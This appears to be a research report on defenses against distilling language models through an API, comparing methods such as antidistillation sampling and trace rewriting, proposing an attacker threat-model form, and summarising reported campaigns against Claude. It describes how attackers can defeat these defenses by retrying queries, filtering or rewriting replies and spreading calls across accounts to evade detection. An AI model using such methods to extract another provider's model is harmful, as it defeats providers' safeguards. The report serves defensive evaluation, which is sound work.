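# Choosing Realistic Attackers for Testing Defenses Against Distillation Through an API

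## How distillation through an API works and how output-level defenses try to stop it

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires the teacher's abilities. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Customers can also distill a model that belongs to somebody else. They use most commercial language models through an API, an interface that lets a program send a text (the prompt) and get a text back. A customer who saves enough of those replies can train a student on them without ever seeing the teacher's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Providers forbid this in their terms of service, and some have also begun to change the replies to try to make them poor training material while keeping them useful to customers.

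How well such a change works depends on the attacker as much as on the defense. An attacker who asks each question once and trains on every reply is easier to stop than one who asks again, throws out the bad replies and cleans up the rest.

### How a student learns from collected replies

An attacker starts with a stock of prompts, mathematics problems for instance, and usually with an openly available model as the future student. Each prompt goes to the API, and the prompt and the reply together form one training example. Then comes supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the student's weights so that, given the prompt, it assigns a higher probability to the teacher's reply. Language models handle text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and the procedure works token by token. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through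 Trace Rewriting*, write the quantity that training minimizes as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{|r_i|}\log P_S\left(r_i^{(t)} \mid q_i,\, r_i^{(<t)}\right)$$

where $q_i$ is a prompt, $r_i$ is the teacher's reply to it, and $P_S$ is the probability the student gives to token number $t$ of that reply after reading the prompt and all the earlier tokens.

The form of a reply matters because it affects how many terms are in the sum. If the teacher returns only "42", the student gets one or two terms to train on and no hint of how to reach 42. A reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer, supplies hundreds or thousands of terms that show how to break the problem down. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which tens of thousands of traces were enough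 to give students comparable reasoning ability.

Token probabilities carry more still. Before it writes each token, the teacher computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the text reveals only the one it drew. An API that also returns the probabilities tells the student which alternatives were nearly as good and which were hopeless, at every position. Many APIs once offered them. Providers have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction, according to Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*

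### Where a provider can intervene

Libon and colleagues sort the existing defenses by level. At the account level, a provider can cap the number of calls, watch for accounts acting together, and enforce its terms of service, none of which changes the replies.

A provider can also watermark its text so that it can later recognize a student trained on it. This detects copying only after the fact, and the student keeps what it learned. In one experiment by Ma and colleagues, a second model planted a secret association between a trigger and a target phrase in 10% of the teacher's traces. Five test questions then exposed an 8-billion-parameter student in all 100 trials, with no false alarms. For a 3-billion-parameter student, five questions worked 55% of the time and twenty worked 99% of the time.

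An output-level defense changes what the teacher returns so that the student learns less from it. From here on, this report considers only defenses of this kind. They are closely related to data poisoning, the sabotage of a model through its training data, as *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) points out, except that the provider is poisoning its own product. In Ma and colleagues' setup, the provider controls only the reply. It cannot choose the prompts, the student or how the training runs, and it must answer each query as it comes. A defense succeeds if students trained on the altered replies score much lower than students trained on the originals, while the teacher's own accuracy hardly suffers.

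### Antidistillation sampling, step by step

Several later papers take as their test case the method of Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) leaves the teacher's weights alone and interferes at the moment when the teacher picks its next token. Normally the teacher draws that token at random according to its probabilities, and a setting called temperature ($\tau$) governs how often it draws an unlikely one. Under ADS each candidate token $x$ also gets a score $\Delta(x)$, an estimate of how much harm a student would suffer from training on it. The teacher then samples from

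$$\tilde p(x) \;\propto\; \exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p_T(x) + \lambda\,\Delta(x)\right)$$

where $p_T(x)$ is the teacher's ordinary probability for the token. With the strength parameter $\lambda$ at zero this is normal sampling. As $\lambda$ grows, harmful tokens displace natural ones. A token that the teacher finds very improbable still needs a large score to get through, and that is what keeps most answers right at moderate strengths.

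$\Delta$ is hard to compute. The defender does not know which student the attacker will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy student. It also picks a loss $\ell$ that measures how badly the proxy does on the task the provider wants to protect. In principle, the defender could train the proxy for one tiny step on token $x$ and measure how much $\ell$ rises. But repeating this for every token in the vocabulary at every position in every reply would take too much computation to be practical.

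Savani and colleagues get around it with a piece of calculus. For a very small training step, the change in $\ell$ is proportional to the inner product of two gradients: the gradient of $\ell$, and the gradient of the proxy's log-probability for $x$. An inner product has no preferred order. So the defender need not move the proxy toward $x$ and look at $\ell$. It can move the proxy in the direction that makes $\ell$ worse, and look at $x$:

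$$\Delta(x) \;\approx\; \frac{\log p_{P+\epsilon g}(x) - \log p_P(x)}{\epsilon}, \qquad g = \nabla \ell$$

In practice the defender computes $g$ once and keeps two copies of the proxy, the original $P$ and a copy shifted slightly in the damaging direction ($\epsilon$ was $10^{-4}$ in the experiments). Given the text so far, ADS favors tokens to which the damaged copy assigns a higher probability than the original does, because those tokens would push a student toward the same damage. The two extra passes through a small model for each token add a manageable but noticeable amount of computation. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) measured generation on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, at 2.9 times the undefended teacher's time.

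The original experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, as the teacher. The proxy was Qwen2.5-3B and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. Because these two come from different model families, the experiments also tested whether harm to the proxy carries over to the student. The student trained on traces from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of competition problems, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains a small set of added weights and freezes the rest.

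ADS was compared with a crude alternative, raising the temperature until the text degrades. This eventually spoils the traces, but the teacher's accuracy has to fall to 20% before the student drops below its undistilled baseline, the score it had before any training on teacher outputs. With ADS, the student drops below that baseline while the teacher still gets 70%. Libon and colleagues summarize the GSM8K result as a loss of about 40% in student accuracy for a loss of 20% in teacher accuracy, and they then set out to re-examine that figure.

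The defense hurts the student more than the teacher, but the teacher still loses a lot of accuracy. The 20% is in percentage points, with 70% as the floor, so the teacher goes from getting roughly one problem in ten wrong to three in ten. Paying customers probably wouldn't accept that. At a milder setting, Allouah and colleagues found that the teacher lost about 5 points on GSM8K, while a student that trained on everything it received lost 23.

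Teacher accuracy is the right basis for comparing such results, because a value of $\lambda$ means little outside the code that uses it. In the first version of the ADS paper, the teacher's accuracy is 71% with $\lambda$ near 0.0036. In the replication by Libon and colleagues, it is 70% with $\lambda$ at 0.107, about thirty times larger. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses $\lambda$ values of 0.0316, 0.05 and 0.18 for low, medium and high poisoning.

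Teacher accuracy can also miss damage to the reasoning, because it measures only whether the final answer is right. One of the sample traces that Savani and colleagues print, from a setting where the teacher scores 71%, answers a question about a painter's monthly sales. The reasoning consists of stray words ("fiber", "drinks") and an apology for being able to help only with XML-RPC requests. A tidy worked solution with the right answer follows, so the reply counts as correct. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes the same pattern, including traces that switch between languages, and calls it "anti-distillation hacking". A customer or an attacker who reads the reasoning would notice at once.

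### Other ways to spoil the output

**Fine-tuning the teacher.** *DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) builds the resistance into the teacher's weights. It retrains only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities, for just 100 steps. The training keeps the teacher's outputs correct while pushing its probabilities away from those of one or more proxy students. A mask limits this push to the reasoning tokens, leaving out the final answer. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek teacher gained 1.5 points on GSM8K and lost 2.4 on ARC, a set of science questions. One student, Llama-3.2-1B, scored 12.9 points lower on GSM8K, and another, Gemma-3-1b-it, scored 39 points lower on a test of common sense.

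The paper is less clear about which baseline the student fell below. It describes the comparison student as untrained in one place and as distilled from the undefended teacher in another. If the comparison student was untrained, the attacker would have done better not to distill at all. If it was distilled from the undefended teacher, the attacker may still have gained something, but less than without the defense. The method also leaves little room for error in setting the weight on the adversarial part of the training. Raising it from 0.00003 to 0.0001 reduced the performance of both teacher and student to nearly zero.

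In **trace rewriting**, the teacher writes as usual and a second model edits the reasoning before the customer sees it. PART, the version by Ding and colleagues, exploits the fact that during fine-tuning a token changes the student's weights substantially if the student found it improbable, and hardly at all if the student expected it. Many of the improbable tokens are self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait", which carry almost no information for a human reader, so PART removes them. It also puts each intermediate conclusion before the steps that lead to it. People read this order easily (mathematicians state a lemma before proving it), but a model struggles to reproduce it because it needs to write the steps before it can reach the conclusion.

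A 1.5-billion-parameter model does the editing, which adds about 4% to the computation for a teacher of DeepSeek-R1's size. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on the edited traces scored 46.88 instead of 54.17 on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam. That 13.5% relative loss would inconvenience an attacker but hardly deter one. Smaller students lost more on some tests, and a 14-billion-parameter student's score fell from 43.75 to 25.83 on the same exam.

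Ma and colleagues report far larger effects. Their rewriter is a general language model instructed to make each trace bad for training while keeping its meaning and answer. Another model proposes candidate instructions, the system scores each by how much proxy students' accuracy falls after training on the rewritten traces, and the model uses the scores to propose the next round. With the best instruction, students' accuracy ended below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, a reduction of up to 61.3%. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH because the rewriter also corrected mistakes.

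In that last experiment, the teacher had 7 billion parameters and the rewriter, gpt-oss-120b, had about 120 billion. A company protecting its best model has no stronger model to do the rewriting, so the gain in accuracy and the quality of the sabotage may not carry over. Allouah and colleagues also found that this kind of rewriting can considerably reduce trace quality.

Large providers visibly use a simpler defense. For at least some models, OpenAI and Anthropic show customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. Customers lose information as a result. Ding and colleagues could match only 18% of the passages in original traces to shortened versions, compared with 91% for their own edited traces. Summaries also make distillation less effective, but students that Allouah and colleagues trained on summaries from commercial models still gained nontrivial ability.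 The same group proposes Product-of-Experts, a method related to ADS that takes less compute and blends the teacher's probabilities with those of a proxy student.

### The usual test

Most of these defenses have been tested in much the same way, and *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) turned that test into a standard procedure. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, answers each of 10,000 prompts once (3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 open-ended). Jiang applies every defense to the same stored answers, so that random variation in the teacher's sampling isn't mistaken for an effect of the defense. Jiang then trains a student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each altered set using LoRA with identical settings, and tests it on three benchmarks: MATH-500 for mathematics, HumanEval+ for code, and MT-Bench for conversation, where another model grades the replies from 1 to 10.

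The study tests nine configurations from three families of defense. In the first, a separate model paraphrases the answers, lightly or heavily. In the second, the provider replaces 5%, 15% or 30% of answers with plausible wrong ones. In the third, the provider withholds part of the reply, either by removing the reasoning or by cutting the text off at 512 or 1,024 tokens. The study does not cover methods that change how the teacher samples, such as ADS.

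Two ratios sum up each result. Distillation effectiveness (DE) is the score of the student trained on defended answers divided by the score of the student trained on undefended ones, so 1 means no protection. Distillation cost (DC) is the share of its own score that the teacher loses to the defense. The strongest setting of each method gave these student scores and averages:

| Defense | MATH-500 (%) | HumanEval+ (%) | MT-Bench | Average DE | Average DC |
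|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 1.000 | – |
| Heaviest paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 1.012 | 0.070 |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 0.980 | 0.098 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 0.811 | 0.311 |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 0.986 | 0.046 |

Across nine defenses and three benchmarks, 26 of the 27 DE values lie between 0.93 and 1.03. The exception came from removing reasoning, which more than halved the student's mathematics score but did not affect its programming score. The small gains on HumanEval+ are probably noise, since 2.4 points is four of the benchmark's 164 problems. Jiang concludes that output-level defenses of these kinds mostly do not work, and that the one that works harms customers about as much as attackers.

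The single success looks doubtful. Under reasoning removal, the teacher's own score on MATH-500 fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, which Jiang attributes to the loss of reasoning. But the defense edits replies that the teacher has already finished, and removing the working from a correct solution should leave a correct answer. Such a steep drop suggests that the editing also lost or garbled many of the answers. If so, bad answers hurt the student's performance along with the missing reasoning, and the experiment is weaker evidence for the value of reasoning traces than it appears.

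DE also has a weakness, because the results leave out the student's score before distillation. Suppose the student had scored 65% on MATH-500 before it saw the teacher's answers. Even a perfect defense, one that kept the student from learning anything from them, would then have a DE of 0.96 and look like a failure in the table. This matters because Jiang deliberately chose a capable student as the realistic starting point, and if a student has little to gain from the teacher, a defense can't lower its score much.

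The failure of paraphrasing also doesn't show that every kind of rewriting fails. Jiang suggests that any edit that keeps a correct answer's meaning also keeps its value for training, but notes that this is an observation from one setting, not a proof. The results of Ding and colleagues are evidence against it. Their edits kept nearly all the content by their own measures but still lowered students' scores by 6 to 12 points on average. The results probably differ because PART targets particular features of long reasoning traces, while DistillGuard's paraphraser had no target and its teacher ran with extended reasoning switched off.

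Jiang calls the attacker in these tests naive. It queries each prompt once, keeps the reply verbatim and trains on all the replies. Jiang warns that a better attacker could check answers with a solver and discard the poisoned ones, or work out which defense is running and adapt to it, so the measured protection is an upper bound. A defense that fails against the naive attacker also fails against better ones, since they can use the same method, but passing is much weaker evidence that a defense works. Libon and colleagues find that the published results for ADS, DOGe and both rewriting methods also rely on an attacker that queries each prompt only once. They want evaluators to state instead how many queries the attacker makes, how many prompts it uses and what it can see through the interface. Their criticism is a little harsh on Ma and colleagues, who also tested students that paraphrased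 the traces or gave more weight to the informative steps.

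## Writing down the attacker before the test

Libon and colleagues describe an attacker by three entries, $(Q, D, P)$. The query budget $Q$ is the total number of calls the attacker can make to the teacher. The data budget $D$ is the number of distinct prompts it has. The interface profile $P$ describes what the API lets it do and see. These entries form a threat model, the computer security term for an explicit statement of what the defender assumes about the attacker.

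$Q$ and $D$ are whole numbers, and $P$ is a description in three parts. The first part lists the inputs the caller can set. These include the prompt and, on some APIs, a system prompt (standing instructions for the whole conversation), the temperature, earlier turns of the conversation, or a prefill (the first words of the model's reply). The second part describes any processing the provider applies after the defense has acted, such as safety filters, a length limit or a summary of the reasoning. The third part lists the outputs, which are the text and anything returned with it, such as token probabilities.

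Some steps could count either as the defense or as part of $P$. A provider may summarize reasoning to save its customers time, to hinder distillation, or both. Libon and colleagues classify such steps by their effect on the attacker, regardless of the provider's motive. An evaluator who tests ADS behind an API that summarizes reasoning should list the summary under $P$, while one who tests summaries alone should treat them as the defense.

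### Why queries and prompts need separate numbers

The usual test, with one query per benchmark problem, makes $Q$ and $D$ equal by default. Libon and colleagues know of no earlier work on extracting language models that separates the two. But they differ for the attacker. Another call means paying a fee and running a slightly higher risk of detection, while another good prompt takes effort to write or find, because it has to draw out something the teacher does well and the student does badly.

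Suppose an attacker has 5,000 mathematics problems. With 15,000 calls, it can ask each problem three times and keep the best reply. With 2,000 calls, it has to pick which problems to ask. Even with exactly 5,000 calls, it can skip some problems and use those calls to retry others that came back wrong. Retries are especially useful against a defense like ADS, which draws tokens at random, because a clean reply may follow a garbled one. When Libon and colleagues held $D$ fixed and raised $Q$, much of the measured protection disappeared.

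The two budgets aren't fully independent, because an attacker can use calls to get new prompts. According to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, some distillers aim to have the model write tens of thousands of unique tasks for later training. So $D$ is best read as the number of prompts the attacker starts with, and the evaluator should say whether the attacker may use the teacher to write more. $Q$ is also less precise than it seems, because it counts calls, while providers usually charge by the token. A long programming session can cost far more than a school mathematics problem.

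### Does local work cost nothing?

This framework counts only prompts and calls to the teacher as resources the attacker uses. It doesn't count anything the attacker does on its own machines, including filtering and cleaning the replies and training the student.

The rule follows from what a provider can control. A provider can set prices, cap the number of calls and close accounts, but it cannot see or stop what the attacker does with a reply after it leaves the provider's servers. A defense that works only if the attacker leaves the gibberish in the training data therefore depends on a condition the provider cannot enforce.

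Governments may have more influence. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, so restricting access to chips also restricts distillation. The company makes this argument in support of export controls, and gives no figures for how much computing power the campaigns used. Even if the argument is right, the limit comes from trade policy, not from the defense under test.

How much the rule overstates a small attacker's abilities depends on the kind of work. Deleting repeated passages takes almost no computing power, and rewriting every reply with another model takes more, but not much. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) generated 7,473 defended replies with a 12-billion-parameter teacher in a little over two hours, on one workstation graphics card with 48 GB of memory. A model of similar size should take about as long to rewrite them. They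 also trained students of up to 8 billion parameters on that card.

Not every attacker can run extensive reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training favors the attempts that succeed. The Oxford and Tübingen researchers who wrote *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* had time on Isambard-AI, a British national computing facility, but still lacked the computing power to apply it to students with more than 3 billion parameters. A large AI company could easily do so, but a start-up with one graphics card couldn't, so a test that assumes unlimited reinforcement learning doesn't realistically represent the start-up.

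The rule also does not distinguish between an attacker's own computers and models that belong to other people. One of the "free" clean-up steps that Libon and colleagues tried uses GPT-4o mini, another provider's paid API, to find the noisy tokens in each reply. They let it only delete tokens, so that it could not add knowledge of its own. Without that restriction, it would be hard to tell whether the student had learned from the teacher or from GPT-4o mini. An evaluator should therefore list any other models the attacker uses and what they are allowed to change.

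Another problem arises with defenses meant to make distillation more expensive. Ngo and Chattopadhyay present theirs as a low-cost deterrent that raises the attacker's costs, including the cost of cleaning up the replies. If a test assumes that clean-up is free, a defense that makes it ten times as expensive gets no credit for that.

Free local work is still the right default when a provider wants to know whether a defense can stop a well-funded rival. A claim about small attackers, or about raising costs, needs an explicit limit on local work, such as a number of GPU-hours and a largest student size. Allouah and colleagues offer another kind of limit, an adaptation budget $\rho$:

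$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{eff}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{rel}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right] \le \rho$$

Here $\pi_{\text{rel}}(\cdot\mid x)$ is the distribution of the defended teacher's replies to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ is the distribution the student effectively trains on after the attacker drops some replies and gives others more weight. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far apart the two distributions are. With $\rho = 0$ the attacker is passive and trains on all the replies unchanged. Keeping only the better half of the replies to each prompt requires $\rho$ to be at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and keeping only the best tenth requires about 2.3.

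This budget describes selection precisely but doesn't measure money or computing time. It also doesn't cover attackers that rewrite replies or train further with reinforcement learning, so it can supplement the triple but can't replace a limit on computing power.

### What the triple leaves open

Libon and colleagues' results depend on more than the three entries that they say fully specify a threat model. They also depend on which student is trained, how it is trained, and which test it is given. Libon and colleagues copied most of these choices from Savani and colleagues to make the results comparable. Changing any of them could change the result for the same $(Q, D, P)$. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) covers attackers' goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge, while the triple covers only some of the capabilities. A threat model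 needs to state five more things.

**The goal.** An attacker may want one skill or a generally capable model. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) argues that distilling a single skill is an especially relevant threat, because the attacker can concentrate its query budget on one valuable ability. The campaigns Anthropic describes focused on abilities such as programming and using software tools. The goal determines which prompts and benchmarks belong in the test, and how much an attacker can achieve with a given $Q$. The description of the goal should also define success. A 5-point improvement in the student is a success for an attacker that only wants a better product than last month's, but not for one that wants to match the teacher.

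The evaluator should name the attacker's starting model and report its performance before distillation, because a defense can't reduce the gain from distillation by much if that gain would be small anyway.

**Knowledge of the defense.** The attacker may suspect nothing, may notice that the replies look odd, or may have read the paper that describes the defense. Even with the same budget, these attackers can treat the same replies quite differently.

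**A means of checking answers.** An attacker can retry the problems that came back wrong only if it can tell which ones they are. This is easy on GSM8K because the dataset includes the answers. For a legal memo or an original proof, checking may be the hardest part, even if computing is free. An attacker could ask the teacher to grade replies, but those queries count toward $Q$. Anthropic says that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used Claude for grading, though it did so to provide a signal for reinforcement learning. Other attacks need different reference material. The reweighting attacker of Allouah and colleagues judges each reply by whether training on it would reduce the student's loss on the target task, measured for example on a held-out set of good examples, which the triple does not include.

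**Training after distillation.** An attacker may keep training the student after distillation, so its score right after training on the teacher's replies may not be final. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* points out that earlier evaluations, including the one by Libon and colleagues, stop at that stage. The usual kind of reinforcement learning for reasoning needs problems with checkable answers. An attacker with an answer key can therefore retry, filter and train further, while one without a key may not be able to do any of these reliably.

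### A worked example: stylistic corruption

The defense of Ngo and Chattopadhyay is a good exercise because they describe parts of their attacker carefully and leave the reader to infer others. It builds on earlier evidence that much of what students gain from reasoning traces comes from copying the traces' style. If so, spoiling the style should reduce the gain even when the answers stay correct.

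The teacher is Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and the defense gives it four disruptive styles. "Scratchpad" is informal thinking aloud. "Distractor" opens by discussing an unrelated subject. "Dead-end" tries a wrong approach, then abandons it and solves the problem properly. "Jargon" replaces ordinary words with technical ones.

The method works on the teacher's activations, the internal numbers that represent the text at each of its 48 layers. To prepare a style, the defender has the teacher answer 200 questions both plainly and in that style, then averages the difference in activations between the two sets of answers. This gives a direction $\hat v$ at each layer, scaled to length 1. While the teacher writes a defended reply, the system adds a little of that direction at two chosen layers:

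$$\tilde x_t = x_t + \alpha\,\lVert x_t\rVert\,\hat v$$

where $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$ and $\alpha$, between 0.03 and 0.1, sets the strength. Multiplying by $\lVert x_t\rVert$, the size of the activation, keeps the push in proportion as activations grow and shrink. It stops after 50 to 150 tokens, depending on the style, because without a limit the distractor style can ramble forever. A keyed random choice decides which style each reply gets.

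The system alters replies only for customers whom a separate detector has flagged as distillers. Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume this detector exists rather than building one, and in their main experiments it catches every query.

They trained four students: Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. On GSM8K, the first three lost between 9% and a little over 11% in accuracy compared with training on unaltered replies. They kept only the MATH500 problems whose answer is a single number, and on these Llama lost 5.7% and the two smaller students lost 10–12%. Qwen3-8B, the strongest student, lost 6–7% across the two benchmarks.

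The table sets out the attacker behind these numbers.

| Field | Attacker in the evaluation | Stated? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Mathematics with short answers; also multiple-choice science and common-sense questions | Benchmarks yes, definition of success **no** |
| $Q$ | Apparently one reply per prompt, so 7,473 calls for GSM8K | **No** |
| $D$ | 7,473 problems for GSM8K; the MATH training set | GSM8K yes, size for MATH **no** |
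| $P$: inputs | A prompt; in one demonstration, also a system prompt | Partly; temperature, prefill and earlier turns **no** |
| $P$: processing | None besides the defense | **No** |
| $P$: outputs | Text only | Yes |
| Share of replies the defense alters | All, with lower shares in a side experiment | Yes |
| Starting model | Four named students | Yes |
| Knowledge of the defense | None in the main test; in the rewriting test, notices odd style but doesn't know the four styles | Yes |
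| Means of checking answers | Removes endless loops and replies with no final answer; apparently keeps wrong ones | Filter yes, access to an answer key **no** |
| Clean-up and other models | None in the main test; two rewriting models in further tests | Yes |
| Limit on local computing | None given; the experiments ran on one 48 GB card | **No** |
| Training on replies | Supervised fine-tuning, three passes over the data | Yes, but full or LoRA **no** |
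| Training after distillation | Apparently none | **No** |

In the paper, "prefill injection" means that the defender starts steering while the teacher is still processing the prompt. The term does not refer to the API feature that lets a customer write the start of a reply, and the paper offers no evidence on whether that feature would weaken the defense.

Some of the gaps, such as the one for $Q$, could change the verdict. In single-style tests on GSM8K, the distractor style did the most damage, lowering the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B by up to 32%. If the system picks each style independently and with equal probability, an attacker that asks every problem twice ($Q = 2D$) gets at least one reply in a style other than the distractor for 15 problems out of 16. Distractor replies are easy to spot because they open with a digression, for example on marine biology. Nobody has run this test, but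 such an attacker could plausibly avoid most of the distractor replies.

Whether the attacker uses an answer key also matters. The training problems in GSM8K and MATH come with answers, so this attacker could have discarded wrong replies but apparently didn't. Doing so might have made little difference here, since most steered replies still end with the correct answer, but it could decide the result for a defense that produces more wrong answers.

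The assumed detector is a bigger issue, and the triple has no obvious entry for it. Libon and colleagues treat detection as a limit on $Q$, because a provider that catches an attacker stops serving it. In this defense, the provider keeps serving the attacker but corrupts the replies. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay altered 50% or less of the training replies, students did about as well as with no defense. The damage became pronounced at 75% and above. They suggest spotting distillers by signs such as an abnormally large number of queries in a short time. An attacker that spread its calls thinly enough to keep half of them unflagged would hardly be affected. An evaluator of this kind of defense therefore has to state what share of the attacker's calls triggers it.

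Ngo and Chattopadhyay did vary the clean-up, and doing so reversed their result. DIPPER, an older paraphrasing model, failed to restore the replies' value for training. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general language model, succeeded with a generic instruction to remove irrelevant passages and write plainly. The instruction didn't name the styles the defense used. After this rewriting, the distractor, dead-end and jargon replies became easier to learn from. Ngo and Chattopadhyay acknowledge that such an attacker can substantially undermine the protection.

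The rewriting model has 14 billion parameters, though, and the teacher only 12 billion. The rewriter was told not to recompute anything, but it could probably have solved many of the problems without the teacher. The experiment has no control group of students trained on the rewriter's own solutions, so it can't show how much of the recovery came from the teacher. The attacker is also an odd one, because it already has a model that may be as good as the one it is copying. A company distilling a leading commercial model would have only rewriters weaker than that model. They might still be good enough, since removing a digression is easier than solving the problem.

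### A form for the evaluator

The form below combines the triple with the additional assumptions. An evaluator should fill in one copy for each attacker before the test starts, so the results can't influence the choice of attacker. "None" and "unlimited" are acceptable entries.

| Field | What to write down | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One skill or general ability; the benchmark; the student score that counts as success | |
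| Query budget $Q$ | Total calls to the teacher, including retries, grading and writing new prompts; a typical reply length | |
| Data budget $D$ | Distinct prompts at the start; where they come from; whether the teacher may write more | |
| $P$: inputs | Which of these the attacker can set: system prompt, temperature, prefill, earlier turns, tools | |
| $P$: processing | Filters, length limits and summaries that the provider applies after the defense | |
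| $P$: outputs | Final answer, reasoning in full or in summary, token probabilities, tool calls | |
| Exposure to the defense | Share of the attacker's calls that get altered replies, and the reason for that figure | |
| Starting model | Name, size, relation to the teacher and to any proxy student, undistilled baseline | |
| Knowledge of the defense | Unaware, suspicious, knows the method, or has the code and settings | |
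| Means of checking answers | Answer key, test program, grading model or nothing; any other reference data | |
| Selection and clean-up | Which replies the attacker drops, reweights or edits, and by what rule | |
| Other models | Each model used for clean-up or grading, what it may change, and its own score on the task | |
| Local computing | Unlimited, or a cap in GPU-hours and student size | |
| Training on the replies | Method, passes over the data, full fine-tuning or LoRA | |
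| Training after distillation | None, or the method, problems and amount; the student's score before and after | |

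## What documented campaigns show about real attackers

An evaluator can fill in parts of the form from real cases. In 2026, American AI companies and three US government agencies published accounts of who distills commercial models, how many calls they make, and which abilities they want to copy. Every figure comes from an accuser, and most come from Anthropic.

### The first public counts

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and the model's reply, so the count corresponds to the query budget $Q$. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services, which resell access and spread the traffic over many accounts. One proxy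 network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

MiniMax concentrated on tool use and agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task by itself over many steps. Moonshot wanted these too, along with data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer, and later tried to extract Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek wanted reasoning on a wide range of tasks. It also had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks this was probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to avoid such subjects.

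Defense experiments mostly use mathematics problems, such as those in GSM8K, that take one reply each. Long coding tasks take many replies, and each reply depends on the results of earlier steps, so a defense that works on GSM8K may not work on long coding tasks.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Experiments with one fixed teacher don't capture this behavior. It would matter for a defense that has to be fitted to each new model, because a provider that took a week to fit it would leave the new model unprotected for days after the attacker had switched to it.

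Two other American companies made similar complaints that month. According to TechInformed, OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party a memo on 12 February accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the abilities of American models. OpenAI also alleged, in a disclosure quoted by Just Security, that DeepSeek employees wrote code to access those models. TechInformed also reports that Google disrupted a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini reveal its reasoning traces.

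### Seven companies and 190 million exchanges

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reports counts more than ten times as large. It covers seven Chinese companies and gives figures for five of them. Each daily average below is the total divided by the number of days in its period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges (at least) | Average per day | What it used Claude for |
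|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million | Reasoning traces for agentic tasks, software engineering and other long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 | Reasoning traces; answering its own customers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 | Reasoning traces; answering its own customers |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 | Reasoning traces; cleaning and grading data |
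| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 | Redoing its own users' conversations and coding sessions |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | – | Training on transcripts bought from data vendors |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | – | Probably collecting exchanges through its own proxy service |

The periods differ so much that the totals are a poor guide to the companies' relative effort. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was over three times as high. Anthropic doesn't explain why it chose these periods. If it picked the busiest weeks for some companies, extending those rates to a full year would exaggerate the scale.

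Exchange counts also don't measure how many training examples a company collected. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the replies as coming from their own models. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training, but it would have needed to answer those customers anyway. Zhipu used most of its traffic to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help with research on its own models, and Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 151 million includes that work.

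Agentic work inflates the count further because each step is a separate exchange. If an average coding task takes 50 steps, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges in February amount to 260,000 tasks, or fewer if it attempted some more than once.

The September cases also show where large companies get their prompts. Xiaomi saved its users' sessions with its own models, then ran them through Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered and then extended a free trial of one model partly to attract developers whose sessions it could use. A company with a popular product therefore has a nearly unlimited supply of realistic prompts, and its data budget $D$ can grow as fast as its query budget.

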